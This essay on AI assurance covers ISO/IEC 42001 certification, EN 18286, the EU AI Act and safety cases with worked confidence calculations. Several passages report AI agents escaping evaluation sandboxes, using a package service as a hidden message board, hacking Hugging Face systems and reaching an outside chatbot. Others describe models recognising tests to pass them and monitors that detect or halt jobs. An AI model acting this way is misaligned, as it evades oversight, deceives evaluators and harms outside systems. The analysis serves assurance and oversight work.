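*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the standard's structure, which it shares with ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. Under Clause 4, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would decide which of its activities the management system covers and whose interests they affect. Clause 5 makes senior managers responsible for an AI policy. Clause 6 requires the company to assess risks, including the effects on applicants, and to plan what to do about them. Clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents. The company then has to carry out its plans (Clause 8), use internal audits and management reviews to check whether they work (Clause 9), and correct what went wrong (Clause 10).

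Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. A company doesn't have to adopt them all. It compares the controls it has chosen with the list and writes a "statement of applicability" explaining what it included and left out. For example, a company that buys all its models ready-made might exclude some controls on development.

Many controls also let the company decide how strict to be. One control requires the company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and by what criteria. The company with the ranking software could require its model to rank equally qualified men and women within one percentage point of each other, or within ten. An auditor can ask for the reasoning behind the figure and check that someone ran the test. But the standard sets no figure, so two companies can meet the same requirement with models that differ greatly in quality.

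### How a company gets the certificate

The standards bodies do not certify anyone. Companies hire a certification body, ideally an accredited one.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. If they find a major nonconformity, such as a required risk assessment that nobody carried out, the company must fix it before it can get the certificate. For a minor one, a credible plan to fix it is usually enough. Certificates are typically valid for three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year and a full audit for renewal.

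The certificate is better evidence than a written policy because someone has checked that people follow the policy, at least in the records sampled. It is much weaker evidence about any particular model. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) point out in *CEDAR-42001* that an audit against the standard does not validate the technical safety or security of the systems the organization manages.

Auditors certifying the developer whose test sandbox leaked through a software mirror would probably see a risk assessment that mentions escapes, a sandbox policy, training records and a sample of closed alerts, all of which could be in order. A normal certification audit would not expose the leak unless the developer had already found it, because auditors do not attack the sandbox. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and later disclosed that its models had reached the internet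 from evaluation environments. The disclosure does not contradict the certificate, which never covered the claim that no model could get out.

The three-year term also fits AI development badly, because a developer might release ten models under one certificate. The yearly audits check that the management system still operates, but they do not have to cover every release.

### The EU regulates the product

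Under the European Union's AI Act, if a system's intended use is high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or identifying people by their faces, the system itself must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets these requirements before putting it on the market.

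Article 17 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that covers 13 matters, from design control and data management to reporting serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't satisfy this requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard's goals and definitions are not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a new standard.

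The result is EN 18286. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, compare it with ISO/IEC 42001 for BSI, a British certification body. They find that ISO/IEC 42001 already covers most of the general management in EN 18286, such as leadership, planning and internal review, but not a strategy for complying with the Act or the reporting of serious incidents to authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how well the organization performs, while the Act requires a provider to monitor each system after sale. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets companies decide whether to adopt data controls that Article 17 makes compulsory. EN 18286 fills these gaps and requires evidence for each AI system in its scope.

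EN 18286 also gives "quality" an unusual meaning. ISO 9000, which defines the terms used in ISO 9001, the general quality standard, ties quality to what customers and other interested parties require. In the draft text of EN 18286, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), quality can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. This makes the standard an odd fit for a company with no high-risk systems. Naderi and colleagues reviewed each clause and judged that such a company could use about 47% of the standard as written and another 37% with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% would have little content without the legal duties. They warn that, without clear declarations, the certified quality would become close to meaningless.

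EN 18286 now has legal force. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the EU's Official Journal. Guidance from before October often describes the standard as not yet cited there, which is out of date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated a week after the decision was published, also reports one harmonized standard as published and the rest as still in development.

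Once EN 18286 is cited in the Official Journal, providers who follow it have a "presumption of conformity" with the parts of the Act that it covers. According to the European Commission, public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity. Assessors should not treat the presumption as evidence, because citing a standard does not change the chance that a hiring model discriminates.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law in force since 27 July, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and biometrics. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

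### Who checks compliance with the Act

For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance through a procedure called internal control. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation and signs a declaration. The Act does not require a third-party assessment before these systems go on sale, although BSI tells prospective customers in its slides that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need one.

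Biometric systems, by contrast, need assessment by a notified body, an organization that a national government has authorized to assess products, unless the provider fully applies harmonized standards or equivalent specifications for the system's own requirements. A provider that does so can choose internal control (self-assessment) instead. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management, so applying it does not by itself permit self-assessment. Biometric providers will need a notified body until the missing standards or specifications are available.

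For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, which often involves a notified body too. According to Naderi and colleagues, a notified body assessing AI audits the quality management system, reviews the technical documentation and verifies models and datasets. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EN 18286 certificate | AI Act conformity assessment |
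|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organization manages AI | How a provider keeps a defined set of AI systems in compliance with the Act | A high-risk system and its provider's quality management |
| Who decides | A certification body | A certification body | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system |
| Effect under the Act | None | Helps to show conformity with a standard that carries a presumption of conformity | Lets the provider put the system on the EU market |

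Nothing in the table covers general-purpose models as such. The Act has separate rules for these models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It instead points developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### What happened at companies with older certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have much of a track record, but economists have studied its relatives for decades.

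David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and surviving adopters grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is about meeting customers' requirements, and workers' safety improved little, if at all, as a side effect. An AI developer could likewise have excellent control over the problems customers complain about but poor control over risks to everyone else.

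A standard aimed at the outcome may do better. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel used US government injury records to estimate that certification to the workplace-safety standard OHSAS 18001 reduced injury and illness cases by about 20%. A reduction that large matters to workers, but it doesn't allow an assessor to conclude much about a single factory. If one in ten comparable factories would otherwise have a serious accident in a given year, a 20% reduction would still leave a certified factory with an 8% chance of having one.

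ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, has a similar record. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities that the government regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjustments for each facility's past emissions and violations. Potoski and Prakash had expected the standard to be a hard case because it involves little monitoring and few sanctions, which they call a "weak sword".

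For comparison, Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied random workplace inspections by California's safety regulator. They compared 409 inspected workplaces in hazardous industries with 409 that were eligible but not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. The inspectors had legal powers and examined the hazards in person. Random selection also makes this result more trustworthy than any from the certificate studies, which had to compare companies that chose certification with companies that didn't.

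Certified companies also vary widely around the averages. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed 172 companies in China with certificates from the ISO 9000 family of quality standards and found that they differed in how thoroughly they put the standard into daily practice. Companies did so more thoroughly when their customers cared about the standard, monitored them and could punish them for neglecting it. Deepa Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that, among facilities with ISO 14001 certificates, those that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly, but a buyer can't distinguish the two groups by the certificate alone.

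### When better companies seek certificates

Selection may explain some of the difference in all the certificate studies. A well-run company may find certification cheap because it already does most of what it requires. It would then have fewer accidents than its competitors even if the certificate changed nothing.

A program that is easy to join may instead attract poor performers, because companies with bad reputations have the most to gain from membership. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a program that the US chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster. At the time, members faced no outside certification and little risk of punishment. They improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

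Selection is a problem for a regulator considering whether to make a standard compulsory. The regulator needs to know whether the standard changes behavior, and selection can make a useless standard look effective. An assessor only wants to know whether a particular developer is sound, so a certificate that mainly sound developers seek is useful evidence even if it changes nothing.

Suppose 60% of sound developers and 20% of unsound ones get a certificate voluntarily. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a certificate should raise an assessor's belief that a developer is sound from 50% to 75%. Now suppose large customers start to insist on certification, nearly every developer hires a consultant and passes, and the shares rise to 95% and 80%. The same certificate should now raise a 50% belief to only 54%, even though the standard and the audit haven't changed. An assessor should therefore ask why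 a developer sought certification, and should expect a certificate to become weaker evidence of soundness as it becomes a condition of doing business. Making the audit harder for unsound developers to pass would prevent this.

### A certified factory and the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that hundreds of thousands of women received. European law required a notified body to approve its quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial gel. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, and a court later sent the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

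TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. The certifier never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its auditors would have found the fraud if they had checked invoices and delivery notes. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice how far a notified body's duties went. In February 2017 the Court of Justice answered that, under the law at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Schmitt lost her case in Germany a few months later. French courts contradicted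 each other for years, until the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent toward a group of the women.

So a certifier could lawfully approve a quality system for a decade without ever checking what was in the product. The evidence was also weakest where it was most needed, in detecting fraud, because a company that carefully fakes its procedures can show the same file at an announced visit as a company that follows them.

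Testing the product would have cost little. Even if only half of the implants contained the wrong gel, an auditor who obtained five at random from hospitals would have had a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of getting at least one faulty implant, and a laboratory could have told the gels apart. Such a test would still have missed many other faults.

The EU later tightened its rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of what they make. The AI Act borrows much of the same product-safety structure, but a notified body that audits a provider's quality management system is allowed, not required, to carry out additional tests of the certified AI system.

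An AI developer could make a similar substitution by running its safety tests on a full-sized model, then saving money by serving customers a compressed version that behaves slightly differently. The test records would be genuine and the procedures complete. To catch this, an auditor could open an ordinary customer account, send the system a few hundred prompts from the safety tests, and compare the results with those on file.

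### Attempts to join the two kinds of evidence

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald give a small example of what testing adds to a review of documents. They used a detailed questionnaire from the German research organization Fraunhofer to assess software that reads emotions from faces, which an art installation relied on to change the course of a film as people watched it. The documents alone showed that the original data contained too little information on race and age to check the system for fairness. When they rebuilt the system and tested it, they found and fixed further problems, including inconsistent performance and gaps in the test procedures themselves.

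The study covered two of the questionnaire's six dimensions, and the same people built, repaired and graded the system, so its final passing grade is weak evidence. The faults they found earlier are more convincing because they had no reason to invent them.

In the United States, two schemes have been paired to make technical testing of AI agents routine. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is responsible for SOC 2 reports on companies' controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that requires repeated technical tests as well as policies. Together, they are meant to give a buyer a SOC 2 report on the company and regular test results for the agent it sells.

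Each half covers a weakness of the other. Suppose testers attack an agent 1,000 times every three months and it never fails. The 3/*n* rule puts its failure rate against attacks of that kind below 0.3%, but only for the version they tested. If the company changes the underlying model the next day, customers may use an untested agent for almost three months. A SOC 2 Type 2 report can cover whether the company controlled and recorded its changes during the period. With that report and the change log, a buyer can check whether the tested version is still in use. Without them, the buyer can't combine four clean quarters into 4,000 trials, because each quarter's test may have been of a different agent.

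The pairing still has the limits of both parts. The agent may recognize the tests, attackers may try something the tests didn't cover, and the company pays for the work. The pairing also works far better for agents with a narrow job, such as handling refunds, than for a general-purpose model.

Surve and colleagues take a different approach with CEDAR-42001, which tries to get more out of the audit record itself. It is meant for AI that controls physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars. The method first records whether the company meets each of 159 requirements that they extracted from Clauses 4 to 10, and leaves that verdict alone. It then adds four things to each entry:

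- the part of the system concerned, such as sensing, control or human supervision;
- how mature the practice is, based on five scores from 0 to 4 for matters such as monitoring and improvement;
- how mature it ought to be, given the harm that a failure could cause;
- what to do next, for example a penetration test or a review of the controller.

In a trial of the method, an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles met 89.9% of the 159 requirements, but only 34.3% of the entries that passed reached the method's category for high assurance. If each requirement had one entry, 143 passed and 49 of those reached that category. Other reasonable definitions of "high assurance" gave between 22.4% and 46.2%.

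These figures show how much a pass can conceal, but not how much it usually does, because the company is fictional. The software always turns the same scores into the same result, but the scores depend on the assessor's judgment, and two assessors might score the same evidence differently.

They also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed maneuver to pull over and dragged the pedestrian, who was still underneath, about 20 feet. It had lost track of her, its control logic triggered a response that was unsafe in a situation nobody had anticipated, and remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators also faulted how Cruise reported the accident.

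CEDAR-42001 sorts these failures by layer and recommends an action for each. This would have helped Cruise's engineers decide whether to start with the sensors, the control software or the remote operators, which a list of unmet clauses would not have done. But the investigators had already found the failures, so the exercise can't show that the method would have found them beforehand. To test that, someone would have to apply it to several companies' records from before anything went wrong, without knowing which companies later had accidents, and see whether the scores predicted the accidents.

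The method also produces no outcome evidence of its own. It is most useful for deciding where to test, and Surve and colleagues state that it does not replace technical testing or estimate how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness.

### Reading the scope

Suppose a supplier sends a hospital a certificate with this scope: "AI management system for the development and operation of the Acme Support Assistant from the Dublin office, in accordance with statement of applicability version 3." The hospital can learn almost everything it needs to know from what this scope includes and what it leaves out.

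The hospital wants to buy Acme's tool for summarizing patient records, but the certificate's scope doesn't mention that tool. The certificate is therefore evidence about a different team at Acme. The two teams may share managers and habits, but nobody has audited the work on the summarizing tool. Even if the scope named the tool, the hospital should check where Acme develops it, because Acme may train the model at an office in another country that the scope doesn't cover.

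A certificate with a scope of "development and operation" covers more than one with a scope of "use". A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the way its staff use other companies' AI, but that certificate provides no evidence about the models the company sells. If Acme builds its assistant on a model from a large developer, Acme's certificate covers how it chose and manages that model, not how the developer trained it.

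Next, the hospital should ask for version 3 of the statement of applicability. If Acme has excluded the controls on testing or data, the statement should include the reasons. The hospital should also ask for the latest audit report, because the certificate does not show how many minor nonconformities the auditors found or whether the same ones return each year. A supplier may have good reasons to black out parts of that report, but if it refuses to show any of it, the hospital has little evidence beyond the certificate.

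The hospital should compare the dates with the product's history. If the last surveillance audit was in March and Acme replaced the underlying model in June, possibly nobody outside the company has checked how it handled the change. Finally, the hospital should look up the certificate in the certification body's register, which should show whether it has been suspended or withdrawn, and check that the body's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

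The hospital can often learn from ten minutes of reading these documents that a genuine certificate is irrelevant to the purchase. If the certificate is relevant, the hospital can ask Acme for the test criteria it set under the standard and the results for the version on sale.

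## Combining both kinds of evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A hospital that follows up a supplier's certificate may end up with an audit report, a change log and a set of test results. The safety case is meant to explain why these documents together show that the tool is safe enough to use, which none of them does on its own.

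### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, an argument and a scope. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement, for example that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Evidence is an artifact, such as a test log or a training record, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that leads from those facts to the claim. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, including the version of the system, who can use it and which safeguards are running.

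The developer usually writes the safety case, someone independent reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides whether to go ahead. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that the top-level claim in a safety case must be about an outcome. "The system is safe enough" is such a claim. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" and "the design follows the safety standard" are not, because both could be true of a dangerous system, but they can still support the top-level claim. A safety case can therefore be an argument about outcomes even if most of its pages describe training, reviews and procedures, as long as it explains how each of them relates to harm.

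A safety case covers one system, while the safety frameworks that AI companies publish cover all of a company's leading models. A developer could use its safety case to show that a model stays below the danger thresholds in its framework, but it would also have to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a general-purpose model that shows how hard it is to connect evidence to a numerical risk limit. They set the limit at a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests, consultations with experts, a report by outside testers who attacked the model, and a forecast of capability gains from better tools. The case covers a year of such gains, after which the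 developer needs a new one. But none of this evidence yields a probability to compare with one in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

### A small safety case for a payment agent

The numbers are easier to work out for a system with a narrow job. Suppose a company wants to buy an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices of up to €5,000. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier's bank account and sends the money. The main hazard is a payment to the wrong account, either by mistake or because a fraudster has planted instructions in an invoice.

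The company pays 200,000 of these invoices a year. If the agent sends 1 payment in 100,000 to the wrong account, the company will lose at most €10,000 in a typical year, which its directors accept. If it sends 1 in 1,000, the company could lose €1 million. The developer therefore has to argue that version 4 of the agent, with its current instructions and tools, sends no more than 1 payment in 100,000 to the wrong account. This claim covers invoices from the company's existing suppliers and applies until anyone changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

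| Branch | Subclaim | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The agent made no wrong payment in 3,000 tests in a row | Test log (outcome evidence) | This agent's failure rate is low |
| Testing | The test invoices are a random sample of real ones | Sampling record (process evidence) | The result applies to real work |
| Testing | The checking program recognizes wrong payments | It caught all 200 that staff planted (outcome evidence about the checker) | The log would show wrong payments if there were any |
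| Testing | The tested version is the one on sale | File fingerprints and change log (process evidence) | The result applies to this version |
| Development | The developer built this version in the same way as 20 earlier ones | Training records (process evidence) | The earlier versions are a fair comparison |
| Development | Of those 20, 18 sent about 1 payment in 100,000 to the wrong account, and 2 sent about 1 in 1,000 | Customers' bank records (outcome evidence about other versions) | This version probably has the lower rate |

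Only the test log is outcome evidence about this agent. The other rows on testing give the company reasons to trust the log, and the rows on development give it reasons to expect a good agent before anyone reads the log.

The wording in the test log matters because evidence should discriminate between a claim and its counterclaim, as Bloomfield and Rushby require in *Assurance 2.0*. Here the counterclaim is that the agent often pays the wrong account. Almost any system will eventually pass 3,000 tests if failures are ignored, so "passed 3,000 tests" is compatible with both the claim and the counterclaim. The evidence discriminates between them only if the agent passed 3,000 tests in a row and failed no others.

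Bloomfield and Rushby also want the subclaims to imply the claim above them, not merely suggest it. This usually requires an extra subclaim that the list is complete. For a set of tests, the extra subclaim would be that only the sampling, the checking and the version could make the result misleading. For the payment agent, the list is incomplete because the table has no row for the claim that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use.

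### Working out the combined confidence

Since 18 of the 20 earlier versions had the lower failure rate, an assessor might give this version a 90% chance of having it too, or odds of 9 to 1. Call an agent good if it sends 1 payment in 100,000 to the wrong account, and bad if it sends 1 in 1,000. A good agent has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row (0.99999^3,000), and a bad one has a 5% chance (0.999^3,000). The clean run therefore multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of about 19.5:

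odds after = 9 × 0.970 ÷ 0.0497 ≈ 176

Odds of 176 to 1 correspond to a confidence of 99.4%. An assessor who gave the development record no weight and started from 50% would reach 95.1% after the same tests. The development branch thus reduces the remaining doubt from 4.9% to 0.6%.

Test failures can also reduce confidence based on a good development record. If the agent had failed one of the 3,000 tests, the assessor's confidence should have dropped from 90% to 64%, because a bad agent is about five times as likely as a good one to fail exactly once.

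Now suppose that a bad agent recognizes and passes 90% of the tests it would otherwise fail, as research on evaluation awareness suggests some models might. It then fails only 1 test in 10,000 and has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.3.

| Confidence before the tests | After 3,000 clean tests, if bad agents do not recognize tests | If bad agents recognize and pass 90% of the tests they would fail |
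|---|---|---|
| 90% (with the development branch) | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| 50% (without it) | 95.1% | 56.7% |

In the last column, almost all the confidence comes from the development branch. To get back to 99.4%, the developer would need about 33,000 clean tests instead of 3,000, and even a good agent would have a 28% chance of failing at least one of them.

The supporting evidence about the tests also affects the result. Suppose bad agents never recognize tests, but there is a 5% chance that the developer tested a good version and sells a different one. Confidence after 3,000 clean tests would then be 98.9% instead of 99.4%, so the doubt nearly doubles. More tests could not raise the likelihood ratio above 20, since a mix-up would let a bad agent pass however many tests the developer ran. A change log that rules out the mix-up is process evidence that strengthens the outcome evidence by removing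 this limit.

### What if the bad agents are only slightly bad?

The calculation is simplified to include only two possible failure rates. A real agent might send 1 payment in 3,000 to the wrong account, or 1 in 20,000. Both rates are higher than the claim allows, but an agent with either rate is much more likely to pass 3,000 tests than an agent that fails once in 1,000 payments.

Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference as an alternative to giving every possible failure rate a probability, which would require an assessor to make up most of the numbers. The assessor instead states only what the evidence supports, for example a 90% chance that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. The remaining 10% could be spread in any way across higher failure rates, so the method considers every possible spread and reports the worst result.

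For the payment agent, the worst answer depends on the question:

- **Is the rate no more than 1 in 100,000?** The confidence stays at 90%. In the worst case, all the bad agents have a rate just above 1 in 100,000, and 3,000 tests cannot distinguish them from good ones.
- **Is the rate no more than 1 in 1,000?** The confidence is at least 99.4%, the same figure as in the simple calculation. Agents just above this limit are the bad ones most likely to pass.
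- **How likely is the next payment to go wrong?** The worst answer is about 1 in 43,000, compared with 1 in 64,000 in the simple calculation. It comes from bad agents that fail about once in 2,800 payments, often enough to do harm but seldom enough to have a one in three chance of passing every test.

With 200,000 invoices a year, the last answer means expecting between four and five wrong payments instead of three, and the directors accepted two. The 99.4% therefore strongly supports a weaker claim than the one the developer made. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar trade-off: an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets a demanding safety level may be 99% confident that it beats the level below.

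The method is particularly useful when there is a good chance that a system never fails. If an assessor is 90% confident of this and the system then passes 3,000 tests, the chance that it will handle the next 3,000 cases without a failure is at least 97.4%. Without the prior confidence, the chance would be about 50%. No assessor could defend 90% confidence that a language model will never pay the wrong account, but one might defend it for a short conventional program that checks each account number against an approved list before releasing the money.

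Conservative Bayesian inference does not check the 90% figure, so its result will still be too optimistic if the 20 earlier versions were a poor comparison.

### When one error undermines both branches

The calculation multiplied the odds from the development branch by the likelihood ratio from the tests. This is correct only if the two branches are conditionally independent, meaning that among agents with the same true failure rate, those with a good development record are no more likely to pass the tests than the others.

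One wrong file can break this condition. Suppose the developer trains the agent to pay accounts on the approved list, and the checking program counts a payment as correct if the account is on that list. If a fraudster gets an account onto the list, the agent will pay the fraudster, and neither the training records nor the test log will show a problem. If half of all bad agents have a shared error like this and look exactly like good ones in the tests, 3,000 clean tests raise the confidence from 90% to only 94.5%, and more tests can never raise it above 94.7%. If the shared error accounts for only a tenth of bad agents, the confidence reaches 98.4%, which still leaves almost three times as much doubt as in the independent case.

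A developer can also make the two kinds of evidence dependent while trying to improve the agent. If the developer adds the invoices the agent got wrong to the training data and then reruns the same tests, the agent may have learned those invoices instead of the general rule. The new training record and the new clean run then both result from adding those invoices.

Safeguards that look separate can depend on the same component, as they did in an incident at OpenAI. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI ran agents in a security test in July 2026 that were supposed to have no contact with each other or with the internet. They had access to an internal service for downloading software packages. The agents wrote files to it and used them as a message board. They also got onto the internet through it and broke into systems belonging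 to the AI company Hugging Face. Because isolation between agents and isolation from the internet both depended on this service, multiplying their failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of both failing together.

To look for shared errors, an assessor can list every person, dataset, model and document behind each branch and see which appear in both. For the payment agent, the approved list would. The remedy is to replace it in one branch, for example by phoning a sample of suppliers to ask whether the money arrived.

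Bloomfield and Rushby suggest modeling any remaining dependence with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how each uncertain fact affects the others. They concede that experts can seldom supply all the probabilities such a model needs, and recommend trying a range of values to see which change the answer. They also report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and got implausible results from every one by altering the original examples slightly.

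When a safety case needs all of its subclaims to be true, small doubts about each one add up. If there are 20 independent subclaims and the assessor is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is only 82%. If the subclaims may not be independent, the assessor can add the doubts to get 20%, which leaves a chance of at least 80%. A long safety case can therefore deserve less confidence than a short one, even when each of its subclaims is well supported.

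### Trying to defeat the case

Bloomfield and Rushby want safety case writers to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and to record each one with the response to it, so that they don't favor their own case. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak for the claim, such as the possibility that the payment agent recognizes tests. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer's complaint about a missing payment.

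A developer can also ask a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This is easier than writing the safety case because one good defeater is enough. For the payment agent, the second team might start with the two earlier versions that failed once in 1,000 payments. If the cause of those failures is unknown, the developer can't show that the current version doesn't have the same fault.

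Bloomfield and Rushby would not accept a safety case until its writers have found and dealt with every credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Some doubt always remains, but they want the writers to know about it and accept it deliberately. If the writers are unsure their list of doubts is complete, the case should include an explicit entry for "other doubts". The standard is demanding, and also hard to check, because a reviewer cannot easily distinguish a team that searched hard and found little from one that barely searched.

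### The Nimrod and its safety case

British nuclear operators began to use safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and railway industries followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulators wanted to set goals and leave companies to show how they met them, because detailed rules could not keep up with the technology.

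The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence, and the defense company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who reviewed the accident for the British government, reported in 2009 that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They left many hazards unresolved and misjudged the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

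People who already believe an aircraft is safe will write a favorable safety case almost as readily if it is dangerous as if it is sound, so the safety case has a likelihood ratio close to one. The 30 years of flying were real outcome evidence, but engineers had altered the aircraft during that time, including by adding midair refueling equipment. The independent adviser did not correct the error either, so the review added little to the safety case.

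Advocates reply that the Nimrod safety case shows what happens when people adopt the document without the thinking behind it. Habli and colleagues describe a safety case as a shared way of thinking about and managing safety, with the written report only its product. They acknowledge that a safety case risks degenerating into bureaucracy without that way of thinking.

The reply fairly reflects Haddon-Cave's findings, since he blamed the way people carried out the work. But it protects safety cases from almost any criticism, because defenders can attribute each failure to the wrong attitude. A comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases would settle the question, but nobody has a good one. Habli and colleagues accept that robust evidence of effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopt safety cases because the approach seems sensible. Buhl and colleagues add that practitioners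 mostly consider them effective. This is weak evidence, because many of those involved with the Nimrod presumably thought so too.

### Safety cases at AI companies

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. The institute's researchers have since published partial examples, including an argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

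OpenAI wants to use safety cases earlier in a model's life. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

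OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It describes the safeguards that such a case would have to defend, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The main protections change from stage to stage, as 日本時事新聞 describes. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm and relies on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, classifiers that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. After release, OpenAI also investigates misuse.

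A test of a model's isolation is central to the safety case for training the model but almost irrelevant to the case for releasing it. An assessor who receives the same documents at every stage should ask which claim each one supports at that stage.

In September, a research agent found a fault in how its environment looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company now has a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure is good evidence about the system, but it can seem to support more than it does because it excludes the time before the order. OpenAI has addressed part of that delay by making the job stop automatically when the monitor detects a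 connection. A safety case for training would now depend on whether the monitor would detect a less obvious route out of the environment.

OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolation, which is sensible because they may find routes that people would miss. But if the isolated models closely resemble the ones testing the isolation, a developer cannot treat the two as independent, because they may share a blind spot. Tests by another company's models, or by people, would help show whether they do.

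### The objection from safety engineering

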